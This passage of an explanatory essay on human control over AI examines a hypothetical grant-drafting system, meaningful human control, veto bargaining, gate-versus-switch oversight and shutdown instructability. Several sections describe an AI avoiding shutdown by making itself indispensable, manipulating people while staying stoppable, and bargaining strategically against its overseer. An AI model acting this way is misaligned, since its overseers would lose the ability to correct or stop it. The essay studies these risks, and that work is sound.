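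"Measuring Goal-Directedness" proposes a score for how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. In a single choice between two options, a mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum. The score depends heavily on which goal one tests. Any system that always responds to the same input in the same way gets the maximum score for the goal of producing its own output, so scoring the drafting system on who gets the grants would be more informative than scoring it on the text of its letters. The score also describes behaviour only under existing conditions, whereas the earlier procedure tests what happens when conditions change.

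Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. Similarly, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that agency depends on the modeller's choice of frame. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse to the maze. If it sees the first mouse walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether that mouse is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and each may be reasoning about the other's reasoning. The calculations soon become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. The graphs in *Discovering Agents* allow mechanisms to affect each other in a loop, but a loop can settle in more than one way. If the minister and the system keep adapting to each other, a change in the minister's preferences may have no single effect to measure.

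### Which changes count?

The result of the intervention test also depends on which changes of preference the tester tries. The system might follow a minister who switches from clubs to libraries but refuse one who wants to fund a cousin's company. If the law forbids such a grant, it seems reasonable to leave that goal out and limit the test to goals the minister could plausibly achieve in office.

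Small changes can mislead too. A minister who asks for 15 library grants instead of 10 may get all 15, because five extra letters are easy to correct by hand, but might get only 26 after asking for 90.

Carey and Everitt show that a guarantee requires strong assumptions. They prove that a system will never leave the human worse off than shutting down would, however the human's preferences change, if and only if it meets two conditions. It must always shut down on request, and it must ensure that the human is "vigilant", meaning that they ask for a shutdown whenever they would expect to be better off with one. But the proof covers only changes of preference that leave the human vigilant. It would not cover a minister who came to like the system so much that they stopped reading its drafts.

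Within those limits, the system has to obey even requests that the human would never normally make, because otherwise the human would lose out after some possible change of mind. Years of drafts that suited the minister are therefore weak evidence of what the system would do if the minister wanted something new.

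## What does "meaningful human control" require?

The intervention test shows whether the minister or the software has more effect on the grants, but not whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for them. "Meaningful human control" is a standard meant to cover both questions. Roughly, a machine is under such control if its behaviour follows human reasons and at least one person understands it well enough to take responsibility for it.

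The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks. Campaigners feared a "responsibility gap", in which a machine kills someone unlawfully and nobody can fairly be blamed.

The principle was popular, but nobody had worked out in detail what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed an account that also covers civilian machines such as self-driving cars. It started from an older philosophical question about how much control people need over their actions to be responsible for them.

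### Control without alternatives

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published a counterexample to the natural idea that people are responsible only if they could have done something else. In his example, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and can force him to do it, perhaps by manipulating his brain, but will intervene only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

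The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory of responsibility on cases like this. They distinguish "regulative control", which includes the power to do something else, from "guidance control", which Jones has and which they think is enough for responsibility.

Guidance control has two conditions. The first is that the process that leads to the action, called the "mechanism", must be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that a person acting through the same process would recognise a strong reason to act differently, and act on it, in a wide enough range of circumstances. Some agoraphobics fail this condition because they can see that a person in the street needs help but cannot make themselves go outside. Jones meets it if his ordinary deliberation responds to reasons. Black's device is irrelevant because it did not produce the action.

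The mechanism must also be the person's own. People make it their own by recognising, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them for those decisions. This excludes brainwashing and subliminal persuasion, but not some strange ways of deciding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision.

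Jones has guidance control, but he does not control the outcome as Chin and colleagues define control. Their definition excludes goals that are certain to come about anyway, and Black made this outcome certain. A theory based on guidance control may therefore correctly identify who should answer for an outcome without identifying who could determine it.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, so they turn Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions into requirements for the machine and the people around it.

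The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and people must be able to verify that it does. If those reasons were different, the system's behaviour would be different too, however many layers of software lie between the humans and the result. The system must also track the relevant facts, and good results are not enough to show that it does. For example, one image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

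The grants software could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the minister wants to fund isolated villages, and the software favours them only because their applications tend to be short. The minister will be happy with the drafts until an isolated village submits a longer application and the software stops favouring it.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver may be incapable of driving safely at the time of a crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

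The same person needs to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the developers know the software misreads budgets in foreign currencies, but assume that checking the drafts is the minister's job. The minister accepts responsibility for the grants, but thinks the software can read any budget. Each has only one of the two kinds of understanding, so nobody satisfies the tracing condition.

However, the minister need not be the person who satisfies tracing, and the software need not track the minister's reasons. Tracking the reasons of designers, legislators or other officials may be enough. The software could therefore be under meaningful human control even if the minister signed every letter without reading it. It could also be under such control and still serve bad aims, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system.

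### Whose reasons, and which ones?

In the humanities grants case, the list of cancelled grants presumably tracked the reasons of DOGE's staff, who chose the question for ChatGPT and decided what to do with the answers. It did not track Michael McDonald's reasons for sparing some grants. Whether the process met the tracking condition therefore depends on whose reasons were relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who disagree about this will also disagree about whether a system is under meaningful human control.

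Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later proposed ordering reasons by how close they are to the action. A driver may want a car to turn right in order to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. The intention to turn is a "proximal" reason, while the plans and values behind it are more "distal". A car can respond perfectly to the steering wheel and still fail to track the driver's plan to get home safely. Likewise, the software might redraft any letter the minister sends back, which tracks a proximal reason, while a shrinking share of the grants goes to the villages the minister wanted to help.

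*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) raises a different problem. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Suppose the minister wants to fund a robotics club because they believe 50 children attend it, but the club closed last year. The minister has a motivating reason to fund the club, but the normative reasons are against it.

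Researchers had mostly applied the tracking condition to motivating reasons, such as intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp argues that it must concern normative reasons, because the theory it is based on does. Drug addicts act on motivating reasons, since they want the drug and believe that taking it will satisfy the craving. But they lack control because they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

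This makes tracking a worse guide to who is in control. If the software refuses to fund the closed club despite the minister's instructions, it may be tracking the normative reasons perfectly. Carey and Everitt's chatbot did the opposite of what users asked but shut down whenever shutting down was best for them, which shows that a system can produce good results for people who have little control over it.

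Veluwenkamp also points out that some normative reasons may not belong to anyone in particular. According to classical utilitarianism, if a library would make villagers happier, that fact is a reason for everyone to support it, including the minister, the developers and the clerk. Software that responds to this reason is not tracking one person's reasons rather than another's, so tracking cannot show who is responsible.

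Veluwenkamp suggests three responses. Defenders of the framework could deny that reasons are shared in this way, but this would conflict with many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then need a new justification for the tracking condition. Or they could use tracing alone to decide who is responsible. Veluwenkamp finds this last option the most plausible.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reply that a person's role can make some reasons specifically theirs. Anyone may have some reason to care about a student's progress, but a supervisor has a particular duty to their own students. Similarly, the minister's office carries duties to parliament and to applicants that the developers do not share. Baum and colleagues accept that this reply works only where someone has such a role.

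### Four properties to design for

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews attempts to apply the idea in defence, driving and healthcare, and criticises how interpretations of it have diverged. One influential attempt, *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), proposes four properties that engineers can design for.

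One requirement is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which automated driving should work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also specify the situations in which a system ought to operate, as judged by the people it affects, and keep the system within those limits. The ministry might let the software draft routine awards but not decide on applications from its developers' relatives.

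People and software also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. In one of the paper's examples, an employer uses software to score video interviews by applicants' facial expressions, words and tone of voice. If the employer and the applicants understand "teamwork" differently, and the software measures something else again, the scores will not reflect what the employer was looking for. The ministry could have a similar problem with the word "rural".

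Another property is that people should not have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. They need a reasonable way to overrule the system, and enough time and information to use it. A manager who just signs off the software's hiring recommendations has authority but may lack the ability to exercise it. The minister has authority over all 1,000 drafts but time to judge only 100, so the ministry should give the minister more help or responsibility for less.

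The last property is an explicit link between what the system does and the decisions of people who are aware of their responsibility when they decide. Others should be able to work back from any outcome to the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose logging all relevant human decisions, and acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. For a rejected applicant, the log might show who chose the ranking criteria, who approved them and who signed the letter.

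### Do drivers feel in control?

Most attempts to measure meaningful human control have involved partly automated cars, whose drivers remain responsible while software does much of the driving. Earlier studies analysed crashes and interviewed users, including 103 Tesla users in a 2025 study. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) argues that crash analyses miss how driver and car interact from moment to moment, and that the interview questions were not designed to measure meaningful human control.

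Twenty-four drivers in a simulator overtook cars and motorcycles on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. Each driver completed one trial with manual steering and eight with automated steering. In every automated trial, the software at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent a crash. In half of these trials, driver and software could turn the wheel at the same time ("shared control"). In the other half, the driver took over completely by applying enough force, and the software resumed steering after the driver let go ("traded control").

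After each automated trial, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed with seven statements. Five were based on three of the four properties, and included statements that the drivers had sufficient control, that the car understood their intentions and that they felt responsible. The other two concerned safety and trust. None covered the fourth property, the moral operational design domain, which was the same in both modes. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the way people drove. They confirmed only one, that drivers felt less understood when they and the software pulled the wheel in opposite directions. Contrary to another prediction, drivers felt more in control when they reacted more slowly to the software's failure. The researchers suggest that reacting late may require a bigger correction, which feels more like being in control.

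The software followed a path recorded in advance and never adapted to the drivers, so those who felt that it understood them were responding to how well its steering happened to suit them. With only 24 participants, all aged 23 to 36 and recruited around one university, the study is mainly a trial of the method. But it gives a good reason not to rely on a minister's own sense of control. If the drafting software's fixed criteria happen to suit the minister, the drafts will rarely need correcting and the minister may feel understood, even though the software would not respond if the minister changed their mind.

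### Control over scientific results

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) adapts the tracking and tracing conditions to scientists who use machine learning. It requires that a method respond to the standards of its discipline and that at least one scientist be able to explain, by those standards, how the method produced its result. Ratti calls this "epistemic control" and treats it as a matter of degree.

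How much control scientists have depends on what they are trying to do. In cancer genomics, the best models use so many variables that biologists cannot translate them into an account of how genes and proteins interact to cause a tumour. Tracking therefore fails when the goal is to explain cancer. But biologists can use the same kind of model to sort tumours into types and check the results against clinical and laboratory measurements. Tracking succeeds for that purpose, even though the model is no easier to understand.

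Ratti adds that a tool may affect which goals scientists pursue. Because these models are good at classification and bad at explanation, biologists who use them may come to value classification more. They would then control how they sort tumours, but the tool would have influenced their decision to sort tumours rather than explain them.

### Rules set in advance

AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, which makes human control harder to arrange. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group, answering messages and accepting or declining meetings at a rate of dozens of items an hour. Having the agent would be of little use if she had to approve every action, but she might find a problem too late if she only looked at general patterns afterwards.

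One proposal is that a person write a "normative agenda" before the AI agent starts work. The agenda states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should take into account when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must ask a human. The agent works within the agenda. The person later inspects what it did, revises the agenda and lets it continue. The agent can call on the person while it works, but under conditions the person has set in advance.

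In their example, the agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines during a week. But students tend to ask for meetings at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have taken the free slots, so most of the refusals go to students. When the head of the group sees the pattern, she realises that supervising students matters more to her than the agenda implied, and she changes it.

This could help the minister, who has no time to read 1,000 drafts but could read an agenda and a few summaries of where the money went. For it to work, people must be able to put reasons and exceptions in the agenda as well as rigid rules, they must be able to read the records, and revisions must reach the software promptly. Baum and colleagues say that where current technology cannot meet these requirements, people should postpone using the agent for high-risk work.

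They also argue that the head of the group must answer for harm within the scope of her role, even if she did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen it, because she had the chance to take precautions. Answering means giving an explanation, and nobody should blame her if she has a good justification or excuse. On this view, she can be responsible for a message she did not control, since she gave up control of individual messages when she delegated them.

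Baum and colleagues worry that their proposal could create an illusion of control. A ministry could keep a well-written agenda, regular inspection reports and a list of revisions without affecting a single grant. They think this "oversight theatre" would be easier to recognise, though still possible, if the agenda had to give real reasons and inspectors examined patterns instead of ticking boxes. Their definition of tracking, under which the agent's behaviour should change when the agenda does, suggests a more direct check. The ministry could apply the intervention test by changing one rule in the agenda and seeing whether the drafts change as intended.

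### Which human, and could they stop it?

Suppose the minister wants to fund libraries and the lead developer wants to fund robotics clubs. The drafts follow the developer's reasons, and the developer understands the software and accepts responsibility for it. If the developer's reasons count as relevant, the software satisfies both tracking and tracing, even though the minister cannot get a library funded. Counting only the minister's reasons because the minister holds the office would mean deciding who ought to be in control before checking whether that person is in control.

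Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (quoted in Veluwenkamp) argue that identifying whose reasons a system tracks helps determine who is in control and to what extent. This is plausible for motivating reasons, because the intervention test could show whether the drafts follow the minister's reasons or the developer's. It is less plausible for normative reasons, because the minister and the developer may share them.

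A failure to meet the conditions also doesn't establish who, if anyone, is in control. Software could fail the tracking condition because it ranks applications by an accidental feature of the form, or because it pursues a goal of its own. In the first case perhaps nobody is in control, while in the second the AI system might be.

Defenders can fairly reply that the framework is meant to prevent responsibility gaps, not to decide who wins a disagreement. But in that case, showing that the grants are "under meaningful human control" does not establish who controls them.

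The conditions also leave open whether the responsible human could stop a grant. A developer who left the company two years ago might understand the software better than anyone and still be responsible for how it works, but be unable to stop a letter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say tracing is meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, not just to find someone to blame, but the condition requires only understanding, or being in a position to understand.

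The requirement that responsibility match ability and authority is a better reply, because Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explicitly require a way for people to intervene. A ministry that met this requirement would have someone who could correct the software or give it new goals. Whether that person could stop a particular grant would still depend on how much time they had before the money went out and what would happen if they refused to sign.

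## Who could stop or reverse the decision?

Under the reversal test, control belongs to whoever could block a decision beforehand, undo it afterwards or dismiss the party that made it. The test concerns what people could do, so a minister who has signed every letter for ten years still passes if they could have refused to sign any one of them. A developer who has left the company fails, however well they understand the software, because they no longer have any of these powers.

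### The master who never interferes

The philosopher Philip Pettit makes the best case for this test, although his subject is freedom. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he imagines someone facing a row of open doors and a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will but never does. The person can go through any door, but only because the doorkeeper allows it, so Pettit considers the doorkeeper "ultimately in charge". He calls this "standby" control, unlike the active control of a doorkeeper who shuts doors. Black has standby control over Jones in Frankfurt's case.

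*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) defines domination as an uncontrolled ability to interfere in someone else's choices. A nineteenth-century wife with a kindly husband might have done much as she pleased, but only while he remained well disposed. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) gives the modern example of an employer who could fire people for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election time.

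By this reasoning, a minister who lets all 1,000 drafts through may still be in control, because the system decides only with the minister's permission. The intervention test leads to the same conclusion if the minister would start rejecting drafts after changing their mind.

Someone can have power over another person without controlling what happens. In an interview with Persuasion, an online magazine, Pettit recalls a Roman image of a master so kind and gullible that his slave can "run rings around" him. The Romans considered this slave unfree, and they were surely right. But if the slave sells half the olives and reports a poor harvest, the master doesn't control the harvest. A minister who could stop using the drafting system tomorrow, but believes everything in its briefings, may be in much the same position.

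A more general objection is that an unused power may be unusable. A minister who chooses not to refuse a grant looks just like one who couldn't refuse it. Pettit partly accepts this, saying that people who don't know they have the means to interfere are, strictly speaking, unable to do so. A new minister who thinks the signature is a formality therefore has the authority to refuse a grant but not the power.

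Critics also complain that, under this definition, domination is everywhere. Thomas Simpson argued that some group of people could always gang up on anyone, whatever the law says. Pettit replies by distinguishing power people already have from power they might acquire. The clerks in the awards office could stop every letter by all refusing to post them, but they don't yet have that power as a group if none of them knows that the others would join in. Developers who can retrain the system this afternoon, however, already have such a power.

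*Does a Mugger Dominate?* similarly argues that a "capacity to interfere" either covers far too much or amounts to no more than actual interference. A clerk left alone with the post one evening could shred the letters, but it would be odd to say that the clerk controls the grants. Chin and colleagues' requirement of reliability excludes the clerk, who could hardly shred the letters every week.

It doesn't deal with people who can reliably block decisions but never make them. Such people have only part of the ability to set goals and achieve them. For example, a federal court ruled the humanities grant cancellations unconstitutional, but no judge decided which projects the agency should have funded.

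### The cost of saying no

A right to refuse is also worth little if refusing leads to something worse. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much it is worth. In their model, an official such as a school superintendent wants the largest possible budget and proposes one to local voters, who can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the law prescribes a fallback, called the status quo outcome, such as last year's budget or no budget at all.

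Suppose the minister and the system have £12 million to divide between libraries and robotics clubs, and we measure the outcome by how many millions go to clubs. The minister's ideal is 0 and the system's is 8, and each prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal. The system knows what the minister wants and makes one proposal, which the minister can only accept or reject. The minister accepts any proposal that gives clubs no more than the status quo does.

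If an old statute would give clubs £10 million when the minister rejects the proposal, the status quo outcome is 10. The minister will then accept anything up to 10, so the system proposes its preferred amount, 8, and gets it. If the status quo outcome is 3, the minister will reject anything above 3, so 3 is the most the system can get. In general, for a status quo outcome of q, the result is the smaller of q and 8. If the minister can amend the proposal, the result is 0 whatever q is.

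Without a veto, the minister would have to accept £8 million. The veto therefore keeps £5 million out of the clubs when the status quo is £3 million, but makes no difference when it is £10 million. The minister approves the proposal in both cases. Cameron and McCarty (2004) conclude in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* that when both sides know each other's preferences, nobody can infer the strength of a veto from how often its holder uses it.

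Romer and Rosenthal also found, in a result they call seemingly perverse, that a large majority of voters may be better off if the superintendent can levy some tax without asking them. If voters must approve every penny, the superintendent can threaten them with no schools at all. Romer and Rosenthal suspected that "zero-base" budgeting, which makes government programmes justify their whole budget afresh, could strengthen the agencies it was meant to restrain. A ministry might make the same mistake with a rule that its drafting contract lapses each year unless the minister accepts the supplier's new terms. If the lapse would leave nobody to write the letters, this apparent safeguard mainly helps the supplier.

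Before 1987, Oregon school districts whose voters rejected a proposed levy often fell back to very low spending or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" set the fallback at no less than the previous year's spending, without adjusting for inflation. Voters could say yes or no in both periods, but *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

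The model also assumes that the system knows exactly what the minister will accept. Suppose the status quo outcome is 0 and the minister wants to give clubs £3 million. A system that knows this will propose 6, the most the minister will accept, because 6 and 0 are equally far from 3. A system that doesn't know this risks rejection. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) shows that it may then do best to offer a menu of everything between the status quo outcome and its own ideal, from which the minister picks 3. This holds under certain conditions, for example if the minister is more likely to want a small change than a large one. Software that learns to predict the minister's decisions could therefore cost the libraries £3 million without any change in the minister's powers.

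Rejecting a proposal may lead the system to compromise, but only if it doesn't know the minister's preferences. If it knows them, it just makes the same proposal again. Even when it doesn't know them, it can sometimes keep its advantage by starting with a low offer, as Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) found in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*. Suppose the system thinks that the minister wants either 3 or, more probably, 5. It first proposes about 2. A minister who wants 3 accepts. A minister who wants 5 refuses, which reveals the preference, and the system then proposes 8. That minister accepts because 8 is closer to 5 than 0 is.

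### Gates and switches

So far the minister has always had to give an answer. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human roles by what happens when the human does nothing. In a constitutive role, the process cannot produce a decision without the human. In a corrective role, it produces decisions by default, but the human can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind when a computer that needs approval is replaced by one that only allows a short time for a veto, although a well-known scale of automation treats this as just one more step.

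The minister's signature is a gate, since no award is valid without it. If the ministry instead sent each letter after 48 hours unless the minister objected, the minister would have a switch. The gate looks safer because no letters go out when the minister is ill, whereas with a switch they all would.

A minister who signs 1,000 award letters without reading them has to approve every award but corrects none. A minister with a switch who examines 100 well-chosen drafts may correct far more. Baum and Laux say that someone like the first minister is not overseeing the system, because an overseer must be prepared to monitor it and able to intervene. They see the same contrast in European law. The EU's data protection rules restrict decisions "based solely on automated processing", which seems to call for a gate, while its AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems effectively, which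 calls for a switch that works.

A gate can also correct decisions if the person at it reads the drafts and sends some back. Baum and Laux accept that one person may have both roles but warn that the roles conflict. Someone who has to approve each item to keep the process moving is part of what they are supposed to be checking. If the ministry counts unsigned letters as delays, the minister has a reason not to look too closely. Baum and Laux suggest that someone outside the process review the overall pattern of decisions.

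### An instruction to stop

An AI system could defeat a person's right to stop it by ignoring the instruction or by making sure nobody gives it. Carey and Everitt propose a standard called "shutdown instructability" to rule out both. It requires, roughly, that the system shut down when told to and not improperly influence whether anyone tells it to.

The formal definition has three conditions. The first is obedience, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 means that the human requests a shutdown and S = 0 means that the system and any other systems it has set to work shut down. The second is that the system ensures the human is vigilant, in the sense described earlier. Together, these two conditions guarantee that the human does no worse than by shutting the system down. That guarantee is worth little if a shutdown would be a disaster, so Carey and Everitt add a third condition, caution, which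 requires the human's expected utility after a shutdown to be at least 0, where 0 is a neutral level of welfare.

The third condition, caution, rules out a system that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the ministry relies so heavily on the drafting system that shutting it down would score −50, while leaving it running scores −10. A vigilant minister leaves it running, so an obedient system has no instruction to disobey. The first two conditions hold, but the minister can do no better than −10.

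Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three conditions gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. Obedience and vigilance ensure that the human does no worse than after a shutdown, and caution ensures that the expected utility after a shutdown is at least 0.

The proof covers a single yes-or-no request and requires obedience and vigilance to be certain. Vigilance and caution depend on the human's true values. Anyone who could fully specify those values could build a system to pursue them directly, and would have much less need to instruct it. Carey and Everitt suggest that designers might approximate vigilance and caution, for example by having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or by favouring actions with small or reversible effects. They also tested three earlier methods for keeping humans in control and found that none meets the standard without strong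 assumptions.

"Shut down" is hard to define. Switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and switching off one that has handed its work to other systems may achieve nothing. Carey and Everitt think a proper shutdown should end the system's influence and responsibly return control to the user.

The definition also permits some manipulation. A system might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. As long as the benefits outweighed the harm, a vigilant human would have no reason to stop it. People could therefore be able to stop the system whenever they needed to and still not have freely chosen what it did in the meantime.

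### From a legal right to a usable power

A right to stop or reverse a decision is usable only if its holder knows when to use it, has time to act, has an alternative, can call on people with the necessary skills, and can bear the consequences. Dependence on an AI system can remove each of these conditions even if the law stays the same.

Knowledge may be the first thing people lose, because years of working with a system can lead them to judge cases by its criteria. Baum and Laux describe a doctor who oversees software that warns of danger in intensive care. The doctor can override any alert, but years of using the software have shaped the doctor's idea of what a patient in danger looks like. If that idea contained a mistake, the doctor would find it hard to notice and would rely on the same idea even when overriding the software. A minister who learned from the system's rankings what a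 good application looks like would have a similar difficulty.

How long someone has to stop a decision depends on when it takes effect. Suppose the system produces 20 letters on Thursday evening and sends them on Friday evening unless the minister objects. Reading the files would take 40 hours at two hours each, but the minister has only a day. The minister could review the letters the following week, but by then could only change how the system handles later applications or try to get the money back, which would be difficult if a village had already spent its grant on a roof. Baum and Laux also distinguish stopping a particular decision from correcting the process that produces future ones.

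An alternative has to be available when the minister needs it. Romer and Rosenthal's voters cannot hold out for the budget they want, because nobody else is allowed to propose one. The minister might be free to choose another supplier, but if only the present system can read the grant records, a rival may need a year to produce its first draft. Two suppliers that use the same underlying model may not offer much choice.

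The loss of skills is harder to notice. Baum and Laux cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation often leaves people with a harder job and less practice at it, because they do very little for long periods and then take over when something unusual happens. If the ministry's grant officers have not assessed an application for five years, the minister can still send a letter back, but nobody may be able to write a better one.

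The consequences of reversal depend partly on the other conditions, because without time, staff or another supplier, stopping the system means stopping the grants. Applicants who are counting on the money will blame the minister. Historians similarly ask whether kings who had the right to dismiss a powerful minister could have governed without one.

The proposal model shows how much this can matter. When the ministry buys the system, its officers can still rewrite any plan, so the minister can amend the proposal to give clubs nothing. After the officers leave, the minister can only accept or reject the proposal. Rejecting it would bring back last year's plan, which gave clubs £3 million, so clubs get £3 million. Then the ministry loses the ability to run last year's plan without the system, and rejecting a proposal would mean paying no grants at all. If the minister considers that as bad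 as giving clubs £10 million, the system can propose £8 million for clubs and the minister will accept. The minister's legal powers are the same throughout, and so is the approval rate if an amended plan counts as approved.

A ministry can protect itself by keeping a tolerable fallback, as Oregon did for its schools. It could keep a few officers in practice, store its records in a format that other software can read, and hold letters back long enough for someone to check them. It could also test its power to stop the system by switching it off for a week each year and having staff award some grants without it. That would give better evidence than the wording of the contract, although staff who cope with a planned week may not cope if the system is suddenly unavailable for a year.

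## Who set the goals?

Under the goals test, whoever decided what the grants are for is in control, and whoever carries out that decision is an instrument. The power to stop a grant doesn't include the power to decide what the grants are for.

The test suits a murder for hire. The patron decides who will die and pays the killer, who picks the weapon, the place and the time. Under the reversal test, the killer might be the one in control, because the killer could call off the murder at the last moment. But the killer has no quarrel with the victim, and the patron could have hired someone else.

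Other instructions are much less specific. In 1170 four knights murdered Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, after King Henry II had raged about him in front of the court. If Henry only wanted an end to Becket's opposition, he set that goal and the knights chose murder as the means.

A minister who tells the drafting system to "improve the grants programme" leaves the system even more to decide. The programme might improve by reaching more people, helping more isolated villages, or backing fewer projects that fail. In each case the minister sets the goal, but the system makes nearly every choice an applicant would notice.

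### Where are the real choices made?

Chin and colleagues arrange goals in a hierarchy. At the top are ideals, which supply the reasons for all the other goals. Below them are strategic goals, which are long-term and often vague, then tactical goals, which are more definite, and then operational goals, which are mostly procedural. In the grants programme, the ideal might be for village life to thrive, and the strategic goal might be for the programme to improve. A tactical goal is to favour the applications that would reach the most people, and an operational goal is to get one particular library funded.

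To find out which level matters most, the ministry could hold the goals at one level fixed, vary those below it and count how many grants change. Suppose it can afford 100 grants. It ranks the applications once by how many people they would reach and once by how isolated the village is, and the minister would accept either ranking as an improvement. If only 20 applicants win under both rankings, the minister's instruction determined at most 20 of the 100 grants. The other 80 depended on which ranking the system chose.

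If the minister had instead asked for libraries in villages that have none, starting with the most isolated, the system might still have had to choose whether to measure isolation in miles or travel time. But the lists produced by the two measures might share 95 grants. The system would do as much work as before, while the minister would have made nearly all the choices that matter. Whoever sets a goal therefore controls only as much as the goal determines. With the vaguer instruction, the minister may control whether the programme improves but not who gets the money.

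Justin Fox's question to ChatGPT in the humanities grants case falls somewhere in between. Fox chose the criterion but did not define "DEI", so the answers depended partly on how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

Chin and colleagues stress that nobody sets all their goals at the start, because some turn out to be unattainable and others lead to new ones. If isolated villages stop applying in March, someone must decide whether to advertise, accept weaker applications or spend the money in towns. If the AI system makes that decision, it is setting goals too, even if the minister wrote all the original ones.

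### Who do people think caused it?

Recent experiments suggest how people weigh setting a goal against carrying it out. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American volunteers about an AI system that hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen them. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party. In the first of five experiments, with 50 participants, Brown asked the system only to "generate money quickly" and it chose to hack the bank. The AI system's average rating as a cause was 80 and Brown's was 42.

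The second and third experiments, with 162 and 160 participants, varied who chose what. The table gives the average causal ratings.

| What happened | Human | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The human orders the hacking and the AI does it | 82 | 62 |
| The human asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| The AI orders the hacking and the human does it | 56 for the AI's order, 84 for the human's act | |
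| The AI asks for money and the human chooses hacking | 27 for the AI's request, 93 for the human's act | |

When the AI system chose the means instead of Brown, the system's rating rose from 62 to 80 and Brown's fell from 82 to 51. Letting the system choose the goal as well made no significant difference, although under the goals test it should have made the most difference. Brown's request for money was innocent, so participants may have been looking for whoever decided to commit the crime.

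When the human and the AI system both intended the hacking, participants gave the human more causal weight in either role. Humans scored 82 for giving the order and 84 for carrying it out, while AI systems scored 56 and 62. In an earlier experiment by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues, where both parties were human, participants generally saw the person who carried out the act as the cause, not the person who instigated it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that autonomy explains the difference, because a human can refuse an order and people may see an AI system as a tool.

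The fourth experiment, with 159 participants, added a developer who had either ignored the results of safety tests or never run them. Participants rated the developer about as causal as Brown when Brown ordered the hacking, and about as causal as the AI system when the system chose it. Adding the developer lowered Brown's ratings but hardly affected the system's. The fifth experiment, with 160 participants, split the AI system into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When Brown asked only for money, his causal rating was 25 instead of 51, though he had done the same thing.

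Working with an AI system can also make people seem more responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants. In each story, a two-member team at a bank made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and it was unclear which member was at fault. Participants held a human member more responsible when the other member was an AI system than when it was another human, by 7 to 14 points out of 100. They did so even when they imagined being that human. The second experiment linked the effect to a belief that AI systems have less autonomy than humans.

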